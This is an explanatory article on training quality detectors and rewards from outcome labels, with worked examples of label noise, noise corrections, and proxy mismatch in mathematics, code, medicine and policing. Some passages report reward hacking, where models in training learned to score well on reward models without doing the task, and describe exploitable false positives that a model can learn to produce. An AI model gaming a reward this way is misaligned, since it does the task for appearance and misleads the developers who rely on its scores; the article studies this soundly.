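# Training Quality Detectors on Task Outcomes Instead of Human Labels: Label Noise and Proxy Mismatch

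## Quality detectors and labels computed from task outcomes

A quality detector is a machine-learning model that scores how good something is, such as a solution to a mathematics problem, a patch to a program, a fingerprint image, or a patient's case for extra care. Developers train it on labelled examples. People can supply the labels by judging each example, or a computer can derive them from a later result, such as whether the final answer matched the key, the patch passed its tests, the matching software recognised the finger, or the patient ran up large bills. A label derived from such a result, with no person judging the item, is an outcome label. Outcome labels cost little and can be produced in huge numbers, but they usually measure something close to what people want, not exactly that.

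### A thousand marked solutions

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 solutions to arithmetic word problems. A short program extracts each final answer, compares it with an answer key, and marks the solution 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. A second model then trains on the marked solutions until it can score new solutions to problems without an answer key.

Each solution here is an item. The marking program is the checker, a fixed procedure that computes the outcome label. The second model is the detector. People want sound reasoning that ends in the right answer, and that property is the target, written Y. The program measures only whether the last number matches the key, and that is the proxy, written Y'. (Usage in the literature is messy. Many papers say "verifier" for the checker and for the detector alike, and a detector that scores a language model's outputs often goes by "reward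 model".)

Now suppose that 600 of the solutions are sound and 400 are flawed. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, gives the example of a string comparison that treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. Suppose that 30 sound solutions fail for this reason, and that 40 flawed solutions contain two mistakes that cancel out, so their final answers are correct.

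| | Marked good (Y' = 1) | Marked bad (Y' = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (Y = 1) | 570 true positives | 30 false negatives | 600 |
| Flawed (Y = 0) | 40 false positives | 360 true negatives | 400 |

The false positive rate is the share of bad items that the checker marks good, here 40 out of 400, or 10%. The false negative rate is the share of good items that it marks bad, here 30 out of 600, or 5%.

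Published error rates need some care, because the denominator changes from paper to paper. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people go through the reasoning behind answers that a checker had accepted, and their "false positive rate" is the flawed share of those accepted answers. By that measure the invented checker scores 40 out of 610, or 6.6%. Their real figures run higher. On problems from the AIME, an American school competition, 16% of the accepted answers from one small mathematics model rested on flawed reasoning, and 26% of those from another. (The samples are tiny: on a set of 90 problems, the percentages work out to 4 of 25 answers and 7 of 27.)

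Whether the 40 lucky solutions count as labeling errors depends on the target. If the developers care only about final answers, the checker labeled those 40 correctly. Gupta and Joshi make the same point about their own definitions, arguing that an error rate is meaningless until someone has specified what the label should have been.

Except for its numbers, the example comes from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues had a model write 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 school-level problems, labeled each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a detector on the labels. They acknowledged that some solutions would reach the right answer through bad reasoning and so be mislabeled.

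### Four kinds of outcome label

Marking by final answer is one way to compute a label from a result. Outcome labels come in four kinds:

- A direct check runs a fixed test on the item itself, such as an answer comparison, a suite of software tests, or a program that verifies a formal proof.
- Success of later steps labels an unfinished item by what follows from it: half a solution counts as good if continuing it to the end tends to produce the right answer (each sampled continuation is a rollout).
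- Performance of a downstream machine labels an input by how well another system copes with it, so that a fingerprint image is good if matching software can identify its owner.
- Records of what people or institutions did stand in for a quality that nobody measured, as when the cost of a patient's care stands in for medical need.

These categories overlap a little. Cobbe and colleagues computed their labels by a direct check, but they trained the detector to predict the result of that check after every token of the solution, which amounts to scoring each partial solution by one continuation.

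Failing a direct check is usually more informative than passing one. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that many checks test necessary conditions for correctness, so a failure is evidence of a fault, while a pass shows only that the check found none of the faults it tests for. In the arithmetic example, a wrong final number means there was an error somewhere (formatting aside), but a right one doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound.

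Records have a different weakness in that they were not created to measure quality. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists several records used as proxies for something else, including cost of care for medical need, re-arrest for recidivism, and loan default for creditworthiness. It also points out that decisions can change the record. Enrolling a patient in a treatment programme may raise their cost of care while improving their health, so the proxy rises even though their medical need has fallen.

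### Three uses of the labels

With the 1,000 marks in hand, developers can do three different things, and the 70 wrong marks do different damage in each.

A detector trained on task outcomes can filter or rank items. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained one on test results to predict whether a proposed code change fixes a reported issue. The paper used the detector to pick 4,000 of 16,000 recorded attempts by a coding model, then trained a second model on the selection. That model fixed 60.6% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, compared with 58.2% after training on a random 4,000 attempts and 58.8% after training on all 16,000. It had fixed 59.6% before this training, so the random and full sets lowered its score, and much of the filter's value on this benchmark lay in keeping bad examples out. When a detector filters items that already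 exist, a wrongly accepted item does little harm beyond taking up a place in the selection.

They can instead use the detector as a reward. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a score, and an update makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The pool of items is then no longer fixed. If the detector overrates some kind of flawed solution and the model happens to produce it, training will make that kind of solution more frequent, and it can become widespread even if it was rare at first. An exploitable false positive is a wrongly accepted kind of output that a model can learn to produce during training.

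A detector that works well for choosing the best of several attempts can fail badly as a reward. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two detectors for coding attempts. Using them to choose the best attempt raised the share of fixed issues by nearly the same amount, 4.7 points for detector A and 4.5 for detector B. But when they were used as rewards, training with A improved smoothly, while training with B became unstable and collapsed. Choosing the best attempt only requires that a good one get the top score, whereas training uses the score of every attempt, and B was much weaker across the full set. Its AUC (the chance that a random good attempt outscores a random bad one) was 0.095 lower than A's, and its scores were about three times worse as estimates of the probability of success. This comparison covers one pair of early, small detectors, so it shows that the gap can occur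 but gives little evidence of how often.

The remaining option is to skip the detector and use the checker's raw output as the model's reward. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a training recipe for open language models. The recipe kept the existing objective for learning from human feedback but replaced the learned reward model with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise.

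Most current systems turn those verdicts into updates with a method called group relative policy optimization. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, the checker gives each a reward $r_i$, and each answer's weight in the update is its distance from the group's average, in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of 16 solutions pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing solution gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The formula doesn't include the target, so a lucky solution that passes gets the same +1.73 as a sound one. Gupta and Joshi observe that the method therefore amplifies whatever the checker accepts.

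Two studies compared rewarding a model with raw test results and rewarding it with a detector trained on test results. Zeng and colleagues trained the same starting model both ways. It fixed 62.4% of the benchmark's 500 issues with test results as the reward and 62.0% with the detector, a difference of two issues. Shum and colleagues found that training with their detector scored 3 points higher than training on test results. Both results call for caution because tests also grade the benchmark. The comparisons therefore measure success at the proxy, not whether the resulting code was closer to what a maintainer would want.

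Much of the recent evidence on label errors comes from RLVR, which uses the same labels to reward models. An answer comparison that wrongly rejects "1/2" makes the same error whether its result trains a detector or rewards a model, so an error rate from an RLVR study also applies to a detector's training set. A detector that fits its labels perfectly will reproduce every error that follows a pattern. The training curves from RLVR studies apply less well to detectors, because a model has no chance to adapt to the mistakes of a filter applied once to a fixed pool, and because a detector adds errors of its own to those in the labels. The evidence also relies heavily on one model family. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

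### Why developers replace human labels

An obvious reason to use outcome labels is cost, since people pay once for a checker and can then grade as many attempts as they like, whereas a human judge costs money for every item. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at the startups that build training tasks for them, and heard typical prices of $200 to $2,000 for a task together with its grader, which is usually automatic. For software, the initial setup can be too expensive. Running a project's tests requires a working copy of the project with all its dependencies, and Zeng and colleagues note that many private and older codebases have no usable tests. A detector trained on test results can be applied to code that has no tests, which is one good reason to train one even where checkers exist.

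Training can also require more labels than people can practically provide. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report from the Chinese company DeepSeek that made RLVR popular, describes a run of 10,400 training steps with 512 graded answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 44 working years. DeepSeek also avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models in training learn to score well on them without doing the task (reward hacking). It did use learned reward models for open-ended requests, where no checker was available, but it limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage because longer exposure encouraged reward hacking.

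A program gives the same item the same mark every time, but the mark still depends on rules that somebody chose. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, therefore overstates the case when it says that RLVR "eliminates the subjectivity" of human preference labels. In one audit cited by Gupta and Joshi, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct, differently written answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a fairer account, describing checkable rewards as often less noisy than human preferences but usually limited to a narrow notion of quality.

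Finally, people cannot judge some items by reading them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, after several independent checking programs had accepted it. Human experts had vetted the short formal statement of the hypothesis, because a proof checker can establish only that the proof proves the statement as written.

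Human labelling becomes difficult well before that extreme. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a detector for proofs written in ordinary language, starting with experts' scores. They found that marking by hand took longer as the problems got harder and the errors subtler, and for the last two rounds of training they replaced it entirely with labels that models generated and cross-checked. They did not use final answers as labels, which they call "an unreliable proxy for reasoning correctness" and which many proof problems lack.

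These reasons explain why developers accept labels they know to be imperfect, but not how the imperfections affect the detector. In the arithmetic example, the detector trains on 610 solutions marked good and 390 marked bad, with nothing to distinguish the 70 wrong marks from the others. If the 30 rejected sound solutions all end in a fraction, the detector can learn to treat fractions as bad, and more data of the same kind will only reinforce this. This is proxy mismatch. If instead the marking program crashed on 30 sound solutions at random, there is no pattern to learn, and with enough examples the detector can largely average the errors away. This is label noise. The false negative rate is 5% in both cases, so error rates alone don't show what a detector will learn from imperfect labels.

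## Label noise and how to correct for it

Label noise is class-conditional when the chance of an error depends only on the item's true class. A checker with such noise marks each bad item good with probability $a$ and each good item bad with probability $b$, and it is no more likely to mislabel a long solution than a short one of the same class. This noise is fairly benign, and anyone who knows $a$ and $b$ can undo much of the damage.

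### What random errors do to a detector

A detector trained on outcome labels learns to estimate $P(Y'=1\mid x)$, the chance that an item with features $x$ gets a positive label. People want $P(Y=1\mid x)$, the chance that the item is good. A positive label can arise in two ways: the item is good and the checker accepts it, or the item is bad and the checker accepts it anyway. Adding the two gives

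$$P(Y'=1\mid x) = (1-b)\,P(Y=1\mid x) + a\,\bigl(1-P(Y=1\mid x)\bigr) = a + (1-a-b)\,P(Y=1\mid x)$$

This is a straight line. As the chance of being good goes from 0 to 1, the chance of a positive label goes from $a$ to $1-b$. The slope, $J = 1-a-b$, is Youden's J, which equals the checker's acceptance rate on good items minus its acceptance rate on bad ones. A perfect checker has a J of 1, a coin flip has a J of 0, and a checker that prefers bad items has a negative J. (The chance of being good can lie between 0 and 1 even without noise, since the features may not settle the matter. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) treats noise as a further uncertainty on top of that one.)

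If $a+b$ is below 1, the line slopes upward, so the items most likely to be good are also the most likely to get a positive label. A detector that estimates the label's probability well will therefore rank items in the same order as one trained on the truth. The cutoff moves, however, because an item with an even chance of being good gets a positive label with probability $a + J/2$, which is 0.5 only when the two error rates are equal. More data helps because the detector's estimates converge to the line, which can be inverted to recover the probability that an item is good.

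Take 1,000 items, of which 400 are good, with $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.15$. The checker accepts 340 of the good items and 30 of the bad ones, so 370 items carry a positive label. J is 0.8, and inverting the line recovers the true share of good items, (0.37 − 0.05)/0.8 = 0.4. An even chance of being good now corresponds to a cutoff of 0.45. A developer who leaves the cutoff at 0.5 requires a 56% chance, and so rejects some items that are more likely good than bad.

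The same inversion works on a single label. A label of 1 becomes (1 − 0.05)/0.8 = 1.1875, and a label of 0 becomes (0 − 0.05)/0.8 = −0.0625. These are strange labels (no item is 119% good), but they have the right averages:

- Good items: 0.85 × 1.1875 + 0.15 × (−0.0625) = 1
- Bad items: 0.05 × 1.1875 + 0.95 × (−0.0625) = 0

The correction removes the bias but increases the variance. In this example, estimating the share of good items to a given precision takes about 1.5 times as many corrected labels as clean ones.

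### Where the theory comes from

Angluin and Laird introduced the simplest model of label noise in 1988, in which labels in both classes are wrong at the same rate, below one half. Later work showed that any family of rules simple enough to learn from clean labels can, in principle, also be learned from labels with this kind of noise.

In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, gave a general method for two different rates. A detector learns by minimising a loss, a penalty for each prediction that depends on the label. Write $\ell_1$ for the penalty if the item is good and $\ell_0$ for the penalty if it is bad. Their corrected loss is

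$$\tilde\ell_1 = \frac{(1-a)\,\ell_1 - b\,\ell_0}{1-a-b}, \qquad \tilde\ell_0 = \frac{(1-b)\,\ell_0 - a\,\ell_1}{1-a-b}$$

where the left-hand formula applies to items labelled good and the right-hand one to items labelled bad. Averaged over the noise, it equals the loss on the true label. With the rates above, an item labelled good contributes $1.1875\,\ell_1 - 0.1875\,\ell_0$, which is what the ordinary loss would give for a label of 1.1875. So the odd label values and the corrected loss are the same correction.

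Natarajan and colleagues also proved that a detector trained this way approaches the best one in its family as the number of noisy labels grows. Their bound on the remaining error has J in a denominator, which implies that, for common families of detectors, the number of labels needed grows roughly as $1/J^2$. Compared with noise-free labels, that is about 1.6 times as many at J = 0.8 and 25 times as many at J = 0.2.

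Their other method is cruder. It weights mistakes on positively labelled items slightly more heavily than mistakes on negatively labelled ones (0.55 against 0.45 in the example), since an item labelled bad has a fair chance of being good. It needs only one number, which developers can tune by cross-validation instead of working out $a$ and $b$. On an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted, the methods reached over 88% accuracy.

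A developer can train a detector to rank well without knowing the noise rates. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) established this, and *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) develops it further. The developer can use noisy labels to optimise the AUC or the balanced error, which is the average of the false positive and false negative rates. Random errors pull every detector's AUC toward 0.5 by the same proportion, so given enough data, the detector with the highest AUC on the noisy labels also has the highest AUC on the true labels.

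### A detector more accurate than its labels

The labels in the example are right for 910 of the 1,000 items. If the features are good enough to separate the two classes completely, a detector that has averaged over many similar items will give every good item a score near 0.85 and every bad item a score near 0.05, and any cutoff in between will sort all 1,000 correctly. The detector is more accurate than its training labels for the same reason that the average of many imprecise measurements can be more accurate than any one of them. Uesato and colleagues found something similar in mathematics, where a detector trained on final-answer labels agreed with human judges better than those labels did.

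Testing on noisy labels too would hide this success. The perfect detector would appear to be wrong 9% of the time, and its AUC would be about 0.91, because 30 of the 370 items labelled good are bad and 60 of the 630 labelled bad are good.

The argument assumes that training averages out label errors. A large network trained on few examples can instead memorise individual labels, including the wrong ones, and it is then no more accurate than the labels.

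### Correcting a reward

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to RLVR. Its backward correction replaces the checker's verdict with its corrected value, so with the rates above, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.1875 and a rejected one gets −0.0625. The correction becomes unstable when the checker is weak, because it divides by J, which is then small. With $a = b = 0.45$, rewards of 1 and 0 become 5.5 and −4.5, and most of the reward the model receives is amplified noise.

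Their forward correction requires only the false negative rate $b$, not $a$. It reweights the update's terms so that the average update has the same direction as it would with perfect labels. Each accepted answer gets a weight of $b$ and each rejected answer a weight of $-(1-b)$, here 0.15 and −0.85. Good answers then average 0.85 × 0.15 − 0.15 × 0.85 = 0, and bad answers average 0.05 × 0.15 − 0.95 × 0.85 = −0.8, which is −J. The direction of the expected update depends only on the gap between these two averages. Changing $a$ would change the size of the gap but not its sign, as long as J stays positive.

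Cai and colleagues found that, with injected noise, both corrections beat uncorrected training across the models and datasets they tested. The forward correction also converged faster and stayed stable under heavier noise. The gains were modest with real checkers, where Gupta and Joshi report 1.2 to 2.8 points over training on the rule-based reward.

Group normalisation subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. The backward correction shifts and scales every reward by the same amounts, so normalisation cancels any correction applied before it. Cai and colleagues apply theirs after normalisation. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) either drops the division or replaces the standard deviation with an estimate of its noise-free value.

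El Mansouri and colleagues tested the version without the division, flipping correct rewards at random at the same rates as in the running example. On school-level mathematics, the small model Qwen3-0.6B scored 71.1% without the correction and 71.8% with it, against 74.3% with clean rewards. Llama-3.2-1B went from 60.1% to 70.6%, which is suspicious because it is five points better than the same model did with clean rewards. Once the group's average is subtracted, this correction just multiplies every answer's weight by 1/J, here 1.25, and adds no information about which answers are right. It does strengthen the reward relative to a penalty that holds the model close to its starting point. They suggest that the correction acts as a kind of regularisation, but the stronger reward seems at least as likely an explanation.

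El Mansouri and colleagues also used real reward models as checkers, with estimated error rates. The largest gain was 6.7 points on mathematics (from 52.5% to 59.2%), and on programming problems two models gained 1.5 and 0.1 points. They argue that the plain correction inside the normalised method is identical to no correction, yet in a control run with one reward model it scored 72.8%, against 76.5% without correction. This drop looks more like ordinary variation between training runs than harm from an incomplete correction, which is their explanation. It is also larger than several of the gains they report, so those gains may be ordinary variation too.

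### How noisy real checkers are

Cai and colleagues measured the error rates of two checkers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and El Mansouri and colleagues measured those of three reward models. The J column is calculated from these error rates.

| Checker | False positive rate | False negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer comparison | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model judging answers | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
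| AceMath-7B-RM, mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM, mathematics | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, programs | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 |

With the last of these, even a program that is certain to be wrong has a 53% chance of a positive label. A detector that learned those labels perfectly could rank programs flawlessly and still accept every one at a cutoff of 0.5, so the right cutoff would be about 0.65.

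Some checkers are weaker still. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* found that public tests caught 82–91% of wrong programs, constraint checks caught 35–56% of wrong answers to logic puzzles, and a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9–13% of the wrong ones. Even if that last checker never rejected a correct answer, its J would be at most 0.13, and by the $1/J^2$ rule it would take more than 50 of its labels to match one clean label.

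### Finding the error rates

The corrections require knowing $a$ and $b$. Menon and colleagues showed that both can be estimated from a detector trained only on noisy labels. The line runs from $a$ to $1-b$, so if some items are certainly bad and others certainly good, the lowest and highest scores of a well-calibrated detector give the two rates. In the running example, the scores would range from 0.05 to 0.85. This method depends on the extremes of the score range, where estimates tend to be least reliable.

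El Mansouri and colleagues instead set aside a fifth of their training problems as a calibration set, with 747 correct and 747 incorrect answers, and counted each reward model's mistakes. Their theory guarantees an estimate of J within 0.108 of the true value at 95% confidence, or within 18% and 24% of its value for the two mathematics models. This guarantee is conservative, and an ordinary confidence interval would be less than half as wide. The incorrect answers are probably a bigger concern than the sample size. The researchers made them by altering numbers in correct answers, and a reward model may spot an altered number more easily than a plausible mistake by the model in training. If so, the measured false positive rate is too low.

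Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck about a tenth of the rejected answers. In the running example, rechecking 63 of the 630 rejections would find about six good items, which implies about 60 good items among all the rejections. With 370 items accepted, the estimate of $b$ is 60/(60 + 370), or 14%. This is slightly below the true 15% because it counts all 370 accepted items as good.

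However, the result depends on the accuracy of the rechecking model. If that model made errors at the rates in the second row of the table, it would also accept about a third of the bad items as good. The estimate of $b$ would then be 40%, and a developer who used it to calculate the share of good items would get 58% instead of 40%. The ranking of the items would not change, because any pair of error rates that sum to less than 1 gives a line that slopes upward.

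Estimated error rates can also become outdated. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker without access to reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones, so its false positive rate rose from 32% to 83%. No single calibration at the start would have been accurate for both. The effect on a training run depends above all on whether J stays positive, since Rad, Filom and colleagues find in *Rate or Fate?* that noise can reverse learning as well as slow it.

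### Rates that differ between groups

In medicine, the error rates often depend on the patient. Tjandra and Wiens (2023), in *Leveraging an Alignment Set in Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, give the example of cardiovascular disease, which doctors are more likely to miss in women than in men. A detector trained on recorded diagnoses therefore learns from labels with a higher $b$ for women.

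Each group now has its own line, $P(Y'=1\mid x) = a_g + J_g\,P(Y=1\mid x)$. Suppose that $a$ is 0.05 for everyone, while $b$ is 0.15 for men and 0.45 for women, so $J$ is 0.8 for men and 0.5 for women. A woman with an 80% chance of disease gets a score of 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.45. A man with a 55% chance gets 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.49, so he ranks above her even though he is less likely to have the disease. The ranking is still correct within each group but not between them, and more data of the same kind will only reinforce the error.

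A developer who knows both groups' rates can invert each line separately, which turns the woman's 0.45 back into 0.8. But this requires knowing which groups matter and having a calibration set for each. Filtering out suspicious labels, a popular remedy for noise, can make the problem worse because it may discard more of the women's cases, as Tjandra and Wiens point out. They train a second network on a small set of cases with both recorded and true labels, then use it to predict how likely each remaining label is to be correct. Labels that are probably wrong get less weight, and groups with many such labels get extra weight to compensate. In predicting acute respiratory failure, this method scored 0.84 on a combined measure of accuracy and fairness, against 0.81 for the next best method. However, the noise in that test was artificial, and the small set must still represent every group.

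Mathematics problems can also be grouped, for example by difficulty. In the study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the checker rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter. Comparing solutions across problems using its labels would systematically undervalue correct solutions to hard problems.

The form of the answer also affects label noise. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) compared checkers with human judgements on a sample chosen to include many disputed answers. Exact text matching agreed with people on 94% of answers that ended in stray spaces, but on only 60% of answers that included a unit.

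### Errors that arrive together

A rule-based checker is deterministic, so its errors can look random only when they are spread across many different items. Attempts at the same problem are not very different, so the checker may make the same error on all of them. For example, if the correct answer is a fraction and the checker mishandles fractions, it may reject every correct attempt.

Xin found a correlation of 0.53 between checker errors within groups of eight answers, using nearly 25,000 groups, each written by one small model to one problem. By the usual formula from survey sampling, eight answers then average out errors only as well as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones. Part of the correlation may come from differences in difficulty between problems, which Xin didn't separate out. Detectors trained on many attempts per problem, as Cobbe and colleagues' were, would gain little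 from the extra attempts. If the correlation held for groups of 100, each group would average out errors only as well as 1.9 independent answers. To average out errors like these, a developer needs more problems, because more attempts at the same ones add very little.

Wrong answer keys are more serious. If a problem's key is wrong, the checker rejects every correct answer, so $b$ is 1, and accepts any incorrect answer that matches the key. If 40% of the incorrect answers match, J for that problem is 1 − 0.4 − 1 = −0.4, and incorrect answers earn more reward on average than correct ones. Problems with correct keys may have a J near 1. A correction that uses one pair of rates for the whole dataset can't fix this, because the reward's sign must be reversed only on the problems with wrong keys.

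Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested Cai and colleagues' forward correction on a mathematics dataset. They replaced half of the answer keys with a model's own wrong answers, which made wrong answers likely to match the key, and gave the correction the true noise rates. The correction did not consistently improve on uncorrected training, and the corrected model was at least 3% less accurate than one trained on clean keys.

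The correction can still help when the independence assumption fails. Cai and colleagues also tested false negatives that depended on the format of the answer, and according to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction scored 31.2 in that test, compared with 20.4 without it. A plausible reason for the difference is that a checker which rejects some good answers but never accepts bad ones has a J of at least zero for every format. Its errors can weaken the reward for some formats, but they never make bad answers score higher than good ones.

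Zhu and Kang repeated their test with mistakes that people had made. They took 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of the reference queries. Models trained on the original examples with the forward correction were 5% to 16% less accurate than models trained on the repaired ones, and one model did worse with the correction than without it.

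## Proxy mismatch and how it differs from noise

Proxy mismatch is disagreement between the label and the target that depends on features available to the detector. The checker's error rates vary with those features, as they did between women and men in the cardiovascular example, so no single correction recovers the truth for all items. Machine-learning theorists call proxy mismatch instance-dependent label noise, and many social scientists call it label bias. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call it systematic error, meaning error that is a function of the question and the answer.

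### A shortcut that scores 0.8

Suppose 125 solutions to competition problems use a shortcut, guessing the final number by extending the pattern in the first few cases. None of the reasoning is sound, so the target is 0 for all 125. But the checker compares only final answers, and it marks 100 of the solutions good because their guesses are right. A detector that can recognise the shortcut learns the average label, 0.8.

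More data makes the detector's score more precise, but the score stays around 0.8. The 95% margin of error is about ±0.07 with 125 examples and about ±0.007 with 12,500. The score is statistically correct, because such a solution has a 0.8 chance of getting a positive label.

Now put the shortcut among 1,000 solutions:

| | Marked good | Marked bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 475 | 0 | 475 |
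| Shortcut | 100 | 25 | 125 |
| Flawed in other ways | 20 | 380 | 400 |

The checker accepts 120 of the 525 flawed solutions, a false positive rate of 23%. If it made these errors at random, every flawed solution would score about 0.23, and the correction for class-conditional noise would lower that to 0. But the errors are concentrated in solutions that use the shortcut, so the correction lowers the shortcut's score only from 0.8 to 0.74 and lowers the other flawed solutions' score from 0.05 to −0.23, although both should be 0.

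How much harm this does depends on whether the detector can recognise the shortcut. If it can't, the 100 wrong marks are just noise. In the extreme case, a detector can't tell any two solutions apart and gives them all the average label, 0.595. A stronger detector that recognises only the shortcut scores solutions that use it at 0.8 and all others at 0.566. The stronger detector has a lower mean squared error when measured against the labels (0.235 versus 0.241) but a higher one when measured against the target (0.298 versus 0.264). A developer who tests only on outcome labels would therefore see the stronger detector as an improvement.

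Large networks are especially prone to learning label errors that depend on the input's features. In *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers on labels with random errors and on labels with the same share of feature-dependent errors. The networks fitted the feature-dependent errors more easily, and their accuracy on clean test images peaked lower with those errors. Stopping training early, a common defence against memorising noise, therefore protects less against proxy mismatch.

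### When an extra feature makes a detector worse

Developers usually give a model every feature they have, on the theory that it will ignore the useless ones. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when this backfires. Let $X$ be the features that a model uses in any case and $Z$ the extra ones. The simple predictor is $\hat Y_X = E[Y'\mid X]$ and the complex one is $\hat Y_{X,Z} = E[Y'\mid X,Z]$. Both are the best possible predictors of the label from their features. Their Theorem 1 compares the two on the target:

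$$E\bigl[(\hat Y_{X,Z}-Y)^2\bigr]-E\bigl[(\hat Y_X-Y)^2\bigr] = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y'\mid X)]-E[\mathrm{Var}(Y'\mid X,Z)]-2\,E\bigl[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y_{X,Z},Y\mid X)\bigr]$$

The left-hand side is positive when the extra features do harm. On the right, the first two terms together are the amount by which $Z$ improves the prediction of the label. This amount is never negative, and it counts against the complex predictor because the more $Z$ moves the predictions, the further they can stray from the target. Only the covariance term can offset it, and only if the complex predictions rise and fall with the target among items that have the same $X$. If the covariance is zero or negative, the simple predictor does better. In the shortcut example, the improvement on the labels is 0.006 and the covariance term adds 0.028, which together make up the rise from 0.264 to 0.298.

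The paper's corollary covers the case of one extra feature that enters the prediction linearly. Developers should leave it out if, with the other features held fixed, it is uncorrelated with the target or its correlations with the target and the label have opposite signs. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. When the covariances are the same for every $X$, the theorem implies that the feature helps only if its covariance with the target is more than half its covariance with the label, so a feature that is a sign of quality can still make the detector worse.

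Independent noise has no such effect. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if the label equals the target plus an error unrelated to any feature, extra features never hurt. Randomly flipped 0/1 labels don't quite fit that description, since an error can only lower a 1 or raise a 0, but the theorem covers them too. If adding $Z$ would cut the squared error by $D$ with clean labels, then under class-conditional noise it cuts it by $J(2-J)D$, where $J$ is the checker's Youden index, so $Z$ still helps for any $J$ between 0 and 1. The usual advice to include every feature is therefore right under noise, but it can be wrong under mismatch.

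Their main illustration is a model of crime and arrest, in which the target is a person's future behaviour and the label is future arrest. Policing in the neighbourhood is $Z$, behaviour is $B_0$ in the past and $B_1$ in the future, and arrests are $A_0$ and $A_1$. All five variables have mean 0 and variance 1, and for both periods

$$B_t = \beta Z + U_{B_t}, \qquad A_t = \alpha Z + \gamma B_t + U_{A_t}$$

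The $U$ terms are random, except that the two behaviour terms have a covariance $\delta$ because people's behaviour tends to persist. The simple model predicts future arrests from past arrests alone, and the complex model also uses the neighbourhood.

Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed area. If policing makes arrest more likely and the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour ($\beta = 0$), that person probably committed fewer offences for the same record and will probably commit fewer in future, but is also more likely to be arrested again. In this case, which the corollary describes, the covariance between neighbourhood and future behaviour, given past arrests, is $-\alpha\gamma\delta$, while the covariance between neighbourhood and future arrests is positive.

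Zanger-Tishler and colleagues set $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ to 0.4. With $\beta = 0$, their equations imply that adding the neighbourhood cuts the mean squared error on arrests from 0.95 to 0.84 but raises the error on behaviour from 0.98 to 1.14. The complex model therefore predicts behaviour less accurately than predicting the average for everybody, which would give an error of 1.00. The simple model predicts behaviour better until $\beta$ reaches about 0.38, which is nearly as strong as the effect of policing on arrests.

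The first of their two case studies uses 25,918 real felony arrests from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. The simple model used age and number of past arrests, and the complex model added whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody records actual offending, so they simulated it, with a parameter $\rho$ for the link between district and offending among people of the same age and record. The simple model had the higher AUC when $\rho$ was negative, and the complex model did when $\rho$ was sufficiently positive. The choice between them depends on $\rho$, which the arrest data don't contain, so the case study can't show which model is better in that county.

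The second case study has a measure closer to the target. It uses a synthetic, privacy-protecting version of the data from a well-known audit of a hospital algorithm trained on spending. It compares two models that predict future medical costs, a complex one with 150 predictors and a simple one with 128, which leaves out past costs and demographic variables. At every programme size tested, the simple model enrolled more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and also more Black patients. This is better evidence than the arrest study because it didn't require assuming the target. However, the 22 predictors were removed together, so the result doesn't show which of them made the complex model worse, and a count of chronic diseases is itself a proxy for medical need.

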